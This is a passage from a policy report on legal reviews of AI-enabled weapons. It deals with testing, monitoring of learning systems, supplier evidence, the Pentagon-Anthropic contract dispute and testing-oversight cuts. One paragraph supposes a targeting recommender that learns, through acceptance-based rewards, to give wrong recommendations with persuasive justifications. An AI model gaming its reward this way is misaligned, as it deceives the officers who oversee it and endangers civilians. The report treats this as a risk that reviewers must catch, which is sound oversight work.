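Regression tests for System B have to allow for its variability. If engineers run the old version twice and its lists differ in 18 per cent of cases, a 20 per cent difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a change. The tests should also cover tasks that the update was not meant to affect, as they should after fine-tuning.

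### Systems that learn in service

One widely supported proposal for systems that learn after deployment is to approve them for a limited set of situations, monitor them in use and review them again at intervals. But Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield, and a periodic review can come too late. If a system learns something dangerous in March and the next review is in June, the army uses the changed weapon for three months without a review.

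Periodic field reviews can satisfy the duty only if each one assesses both how the system behaves now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. The greater the legal risk from what it could learn, the tighter the limits on its learning or the shorter the interval between reviews must be.

Some kinds of learning are quite easy to test for in advance. Suppose System A may adjust the score at which it dives, but only between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.8, it would attack every vehicle that it would attack at a higher setting. Testers who measure false dives at 0.8 have therefore covered the worst case for the whole range.

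If System A could instead retrain its own classifier in the field, reviewers would have no such worst case to test. Retraining could produce an enormous number of different classifiers, and nobody can list the experiences that would lead to each. With current methods, a reviewer could hardly approve this kind of learning for a function that selects targets, though the same munition might safely learn to save its battery in a strong wind.

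The purpose of the learning is also a poor guide to its risk. A system that learns to hit moving vehicles by aiming slightly ahead of them is doing the same task more efficiently, and may need no new review. If it also learns that vehicles are easier to hit when they stop at a crowded junction, it is still doing the same task but endangers more civilians. A reviewer could permit the first kind of learning and require software that stops the system from attacking any closer to civilians than the original review assumed.

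System B could learn from its users. If its developers reward the model whenever an officer accepts a recommendation, it will learn to produce recommendations that officers accept, including wrong ones with persuasive justifications. Its acceptance rate would rise, and a headquarters might think the system had improved.

Buchan says testing has limits partly because learning systems may behave in new ways. This is hard to reconcile with his objection to continuous review. Under his own test, a material change that a system makes to itself should require a new review, but nobody would know about the change unless someone was watching for it. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested in 2017 that a system might report its own learning, so that users would know when a new review could be necessary. Such reports would help if they recorded measured changes in behaviour on a fixed set of cases, not just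 the fact that the model had updated itself.

### Approvals that allow for change

The simplest solution is to freeze the model. Its parameters stay fixed in service, and every change is issued as a numbered release that engineers can compare with the last one. For System B, the frozen version has to include the model, the instructions, the settings and the list of connected databases.

A frozen classifier can become less reliable as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. If an update stops System A from attacking ambulances, a slow review also keeps the more dangerous version in use for longer. A ministry could suspend the old version where ambulances are likely and approve the new one first for the conditions that testers have already checked.

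Lawyers and engineers can save time by agreeing beforehand which changes need which response. For System A, the agreement might look like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Navigation fix that leaves every targeting output on stored flights the same | Engineers record it and the approval continues |
| Retraining on more images of familiar vehicles, with no new false dives | Regression tests and a short flight programme |
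| New camera, lower dive score or any new type of false dive | New flights, and the reviewer decides before use |
| New class of target, new theatre or learning in flight | Full review |

Such an agreement settles which changes count as "material" before anyone is under pressure to release an update. It also lets reviewers divide the work. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* considers an arrangement in which the US Army would conduct one overarching review of a base system and let legal staff in the theatre review modifications. The post also urges the Army to decide when retraining a reviewed system on new enemy tactics becomes a substantial modification. Without an agreed range of changes, a lawyer in the field would have to make that decision, perhaps on the eve of an operation. If the range were already agreed, the lawyer would mainly check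 that the update stayed within it and had passed the required tests.

Reviewers of cyber weapons have dealt with frequent changes for longer than reviewers of AI-enabled systems. Vestner and Borgesano, writing for the Lieber Institute, explain that armed forces may have to modify and review cyber tools repeatedly, even during hostilities. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that don't alter the operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano think the same standard could work for AI, though they admit the boundary between the two kinds of change is hard to define.

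The comparison is useful for the timing of reviews but less useful for deciding which changes are minor. When programmers modify an ordinary cyber tool, they can compare the old and new code to see which functions changed. Comparing two versions of System A's classifier would show millions of slightly different numbers, and a reviewer could not tell from the size of those differences whether the new version attacks milk tankers. Reviewers therefore have to judge a learned model's operational effects from tests.

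Monitoring in use can catch some of what the tests miss, but slowly. Suppose an army investigates 100 dives a month, and a change in the enemy's camouflage raises the share of wrong dives from 1 to 3 per cent. An alarm triggered by four or more wrong dives in a month would give a false alarm about one month in fifty, but would detect the real increase in only about 35 per cent of months. On average, nearly three months would pass, with more than eight wrong dives, before anyone responded. System A's wrong dives are also harder to count, because it has no radio link and destroys itself when it strikes, so somebody has to inspect the site afterwards. Engineers could get earlier warning by running the classifier on footage from reconnaissance drones and having people check a sample of its identifications.

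A reviewer can also write an approval that lapses unless renewed. System A's might end after six months, or earlier if the fingerprint of the model file changes, the army moves to another region, or monitors find a wrong dive of a kind that the tests did not predict. An expiry date covers cases where the system is unchanged but the enemy has started moving troops in civilian lorries. It also stops a unit from continuing to use the munition just because nobody checked whether the old evidence still applied.

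## Getting the evidence to the reviewer

Suppose an engineer at System A's manufacturer discovers in March that the newest classifier causes the munition to dive on milk tankers. She records the fault and her team starts work on a fix. In June a ministry lawyer approves the munition after reading a test summary that does not mention tankers. The lawyer would have known what to do with the engineer's evidence, but no contract required anyone to send it.

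Goussac and Liivoja observe that private developers hold much of the information a review needs, but the state remains responsible for conducting it. They list trade secrets, possible liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise as barriers to sharing that information. Ministries also create barriers when they cut test staff or buy weapons faster than anyone can test them.

### What companies know and what contracts make them share

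A manufacturer tests a classifier many times while building it, so it knows which versions it abandoned and which vehicles are still hard to classify. The Lieber Institute post on legal reviews quotes an earlier report saying that industry may have "extensive amounts of performance data" that would be useful to reviewers. Unless the contract requires more, the reviewer probably sees only the results that help sell the product.

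Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this secret, since training data and methods are expensive to develop and a rival could copy them. But a reviewer needs much less than a rival would want. Error counts for each condition, the log of known faults and the fingerprint of the model file reveal little about how the company trained the model. If engineers need to examine the model's internals, they can do so on the company's premises or on a ministry computer with no outside connection.

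Liability is a harder problem because a written list of known faults could become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious supplier may prefer not to write one. A contract could reverse that incentive by protecting suppliers that report faults before the weapon enters service and penalising those that conceal them.

The best time to ask for evidence is before signing the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for SIPRI, points out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. It suggests using the contract to require the documents that legal reviewers need and further assessments as the system changes. For System A, the most useful terms would give the ministry every test result (including those of abandoned versions), notice of any change to the model file, and a right to send in testers of its choosing.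 The American military's 2022 plan for responsible AI had already called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when a product cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.

Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols. A start-up that knew the requirements before training its classifier could collect the right pictures from the beginning. Suppliers might meet a published error rate by testing in the easiest conditions they could find, so a ministry would have to publish the test conditions too.

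Small states have less power to insist on any of this. A company that sells thousands of munitions to a large army may not open its files for a customer who wants twenty. Arguello's brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, which grew out of United Nations meetings in June 2026, warns that states can import dependency when they buy military AI, and stresses auditability and checks before purchase. Several small states could buy together and demand the same documents. That would help less if the supplier sold the model as a service and updated it through its own cloud, because the buyers might never hold a copy to examine.

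### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials in an AI strategy to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove those limits, and Anthropic refused. The fullest public account of what each side said is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

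Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He told the department in January that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

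At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. That month a Pentagon spokesman also said that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed less about what Claude should do immediately than about who could set limits on it later. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that supports the department's side, makes the serious argument that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on.

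Anthropic gave its final refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the appeal court's opinion.

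Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

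The "any lawful use" clause makes legal review more important, because the user's judgement of what is lawful becomes the main limit on how the system is used. That judgement requires evidence about the system's reliability, but the clause does not by itself oblige the supplier to provide any.

The court record also shows how such evidence can be split between a company and the department. Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail but cannot directly see how the department uses them. Its government models record risk scores for users' requests, but the company cannot see the scores. The department knows how it uses the models but has to ask Anthropic for much of what the company learned in testing. A reviewer of System B would need to know both how its models fail and how they are used.

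Even a published test report may describe a different version of the model from the one under review. In 2025 a commercial Claude model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the version made for national security customers. A ministry that relied on a company's public results for System B's base model would have to check that the military version behaves the same way.

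Some of the judges' reasoning would apply to any supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing it therefore doesn't remove the problem, and a reviewer should ask the new supplier for the same evidence even if that supplier has raised no concerns. Other companies might now hesitate to tell the Pentagon that their models are unreliable, but the department objected to Anthropic's limits and public criticism, not to its reports of technical faults.

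### Fewer people to check the tests

Evidence from a company is more useful if someone independent can check it. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the realistic trials that the armed services run before they field major weapons. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 of the 94 were civilians, so the order cut nearly two-thirds of the civilian posts. The order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

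Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, and former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. That is plausible for a new lorry but less reassuring for System A, because a service that urgently wants the munition would choose the test conditions with less outside scrutiny.

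A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The office had lost many of the officers who assess individual programmes. At the size Hegseth ordered, it has nearly four systems for every member of staff, including administrators. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the GAO also found that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight.

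Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, quotes a warning about weapons that reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The lack of documentation matters because a legal reviewer can't write a restriction for a weakness that testers had no time to record. If testers have written down that System A performs badly at dusk, the reviewer can forbid its use at dusk.

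The Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Lawyers inside the department may still be able to read the results, so the change matters more to outside experts and foreign buyers who used the public reports to check a manufacturer's claims.

Test ranges are limited too. Covering System A's restricted conditions would take 24,000 passes. At 80 passes a day, that would occupy a range for 300 days, and other weapons are queued for testing there.

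The reviewer also has to understand the results. SIPRI describes a shortage of people in the armed forces who understand AI, and those who do are unlikely to work in the legal branch. A lawyer should at least know why a 99 per cent score can fall to 32 per cent when most vehicles are civilian, and why no failures in 30 trials is weak evidence. A ministry could teach this in a few days using real test reports, then give reviewers a file with something deliberately left out, to see who notices. For harder questions, the reviewer needs an engineer who doesn't work for the project and has time to read the file.

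### How much speed a review can allow

Governments have good reasons for wanting to buy military AI quickly. Goussac and Boulanin note that the F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011, whereas AI companies measure product cycles in weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advantage from new AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. When a unit is short of artillery, soldiers can die because a purchase is slow. Delay can also harm civilians if the army keeps using a less accurate weapon in the meantime.

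Other governments are trying to match some of that pace. The US Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain has limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three, and wants to field basic versions early and improve them in service. Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of products funded or sold through its state scheme, but has published few details. Goussac and Boulanin find no public explanation of how US officials reconcile the faster timetable with thorough legal, safety and ethical review.

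The amount of testing a weapon needs depends on how widely the army wants to use it. Showing that System A dives on fewer than 1 in 4,000 civilian vehicles would take about 12,000 clean passes, or 150 days of flying. If the enemy changes its camouflage after six months, testing would use up most of the period in which the classifier works well. But 300 clean passes take four days and could support an approval for one recently surveyed stretch of desert where nearly every vehicle belongs to the enemy. Testers could then add conditions, and the reviewer could widen the approval as results came in.

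This would fit the British approach quite well if the basic version were approved only for a narrow set of uses. It would not allow an army to field System A everywhere and collect the evidence afterwards, because the state must decide whether a use is lawful before its forces rely on the system for it. A reviewer under pressure should therefore permit fewer uses before reducing the testing required for any of them.

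### What secrecy protects

An honest test report lists a weapon's weaknesses. If an enemy learned that System A misses tanks under wet netting, it would cover its tanks with wet netting, and it could exploit a harmful paint pattern just as easily. Governments are right to keep such findings from the public, but this doesn't justify withholding them from the reviewer, who works for the same government.

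Classification causes more trouble for people outside the ministry. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to be cleared to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If an independent test company had to wait that long, a classifier updated monthly would change 18 times before the company could examine it. The manufacturer's engineers may also not be allowed to see the combat footage that would explain why their munition struck the wrong vehicle.

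A ministry can reduce both problems by giving security clearances to a pool of outside engineers before it needs them, and by writing reports in two parts. The main part would contain the claims, the test conditions, and the restrictions that officers need to know when they launch System A. A more secret annex would describe exactly how to deceive the system, including details such as the paint pattern, which those officers seldom need.

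### A file the reviewer can use

Giving the reviewer all the evidence may not help, because a lawyer who receives 4,000 pages of test logs a week before the decision will probably rely on the summary. Two existing kinds of document suggest a better arrangement. AI companies publish system cards with major models, describing how they tested each model and where it performed badly. Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous systems write assurance cases, the structured arguments that the Pentagon's autonomy guidebook recommends.

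For a legal review, a defence system card could open with the model's fingerprint, its expected use, the source of its training data and a log of known faults. The argument would follow as a series of entries, each beginning with a rule of law and ending with an instruction to users. Goussac and Boulanin's list of what states should specify, which includes error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols, would supply much of the content. One entry for System A might look like this:

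| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal rule | Distinction: direct attacks only at military objectives |
| Claim | Over dry desert on summer days, the munition dives on fewer than 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it passes |
| Evidence | 300 passes over 40 types of civilian vehicle without a dive, flown by the ministry's testers with the model file now on offer |
| Known gap | No passes over wet ground, although engineers found that the classifier responds to mud; only 12 passes over ambulances |
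| Condition of use | No launch after rain, over farmland or where ambulances are likely; at most 47 civilian vehicles in the area for every ten armoured ones |

The claim and the evidence alone would be misleading. Twelve clean passes support only a failure rate of under 22 per cent for ambulances, so an officer who read only the claim might think ambulances were much safer than the tests showed. The limit of 47 civilian vehicles depends on the ministry's decision to accept one wrong dive in twenty, and the full file should name the official who made that decision.

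Each gap in the entry leads to a restriction, which the reviewer can lift when testers close the gap. Four days of clean passes over wet ground, for example, might be enough to allow launches after rain. If a gap has no matching restriction, an official should have to explain why the ministry accepts the risk.

An entry for System B would depend more on people. Under the rule that attackers must verify their targets, the claim might be that officers given three minutes per recommendation reject at least 95 per cent of false recommendations. The evidence would come from an exercise with planted errors. If the exercise contained no conflicting reports, the condition might require a second officer to check any target on which the sources disagree.

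Such a file can still be wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A manufacturer that wants to sell System A has an even stronger motive to look for supporting evidence. The ministry should therefore pay someone else to look for gaps in the file, and give that person access to the raw results.

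### Outside testers, allies and disclosure

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, either by keeping the expertise inside government or by using trusted outside evaluators. Britain began trying a mixture of the two in November 2025 with its AI Model Arena, a platform developed with the company Advai to compare models against the ministry's own measures of performance, reliability, robustness and security.

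A common testing platform makes results easier to compare and saves each project from inventing its own tests. But suppliers may learn to do well on a fixed set of tests, and a platform that examines only models would leave out System A's launch procedures and System B's officers. Outside testers depend on whoever pays them, and a manufacturer that chooses its own tester can choose a lenient one, so the ministry should appoint the tester and receive the results directly. The ministry still needs some experts of its own to judge the outside testers' work.

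Allies could save much effort by sharing test results. If two armies each fly 150 clean passes with System A, each can support a claim that the failure rate is under about 2 per cent. Their combined 300 passes support a claim of under 1 per cent. The results can be combined this way only if both armies used the same model file under comparable conditions and reported every failure. They might gain more by dividing the work, with one army testing in snow and the other in desert.

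Shared data would let each state reach its own legal conclusion, which matters because allies have joined different treaties. The main obstacle is trust, because a state that shares data on failures reveals how to defeat its weapons, and a leak from one ally would expose them all. Close allies that buy the same munition could begin by sharing failures that endanger civilians, such as dives on ambulances, and withhold results on missed tanks. Goussac and Boulanin want states to discuss procurement in international forums, partly because each government is working out the same problems alone.

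Publishing how a state conducts reviews, without the results, carries much less risk. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose how they review a system, at what points in its life and against which standards. Some governments have already shared this with each other at Australia's expert meetings. Disclosure helps states without a review procedure set one up, and it would show whether a country's reviewers look at software like System B at all. It cannot show that the reviewers followed their method or saw the manufacturer's fault log.

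Legislators who can read classified documents could check some of that in private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Each year, the committees could ask for the evidence file behind one approval, chosen at random after the Pentagon's lawyers have signed it.
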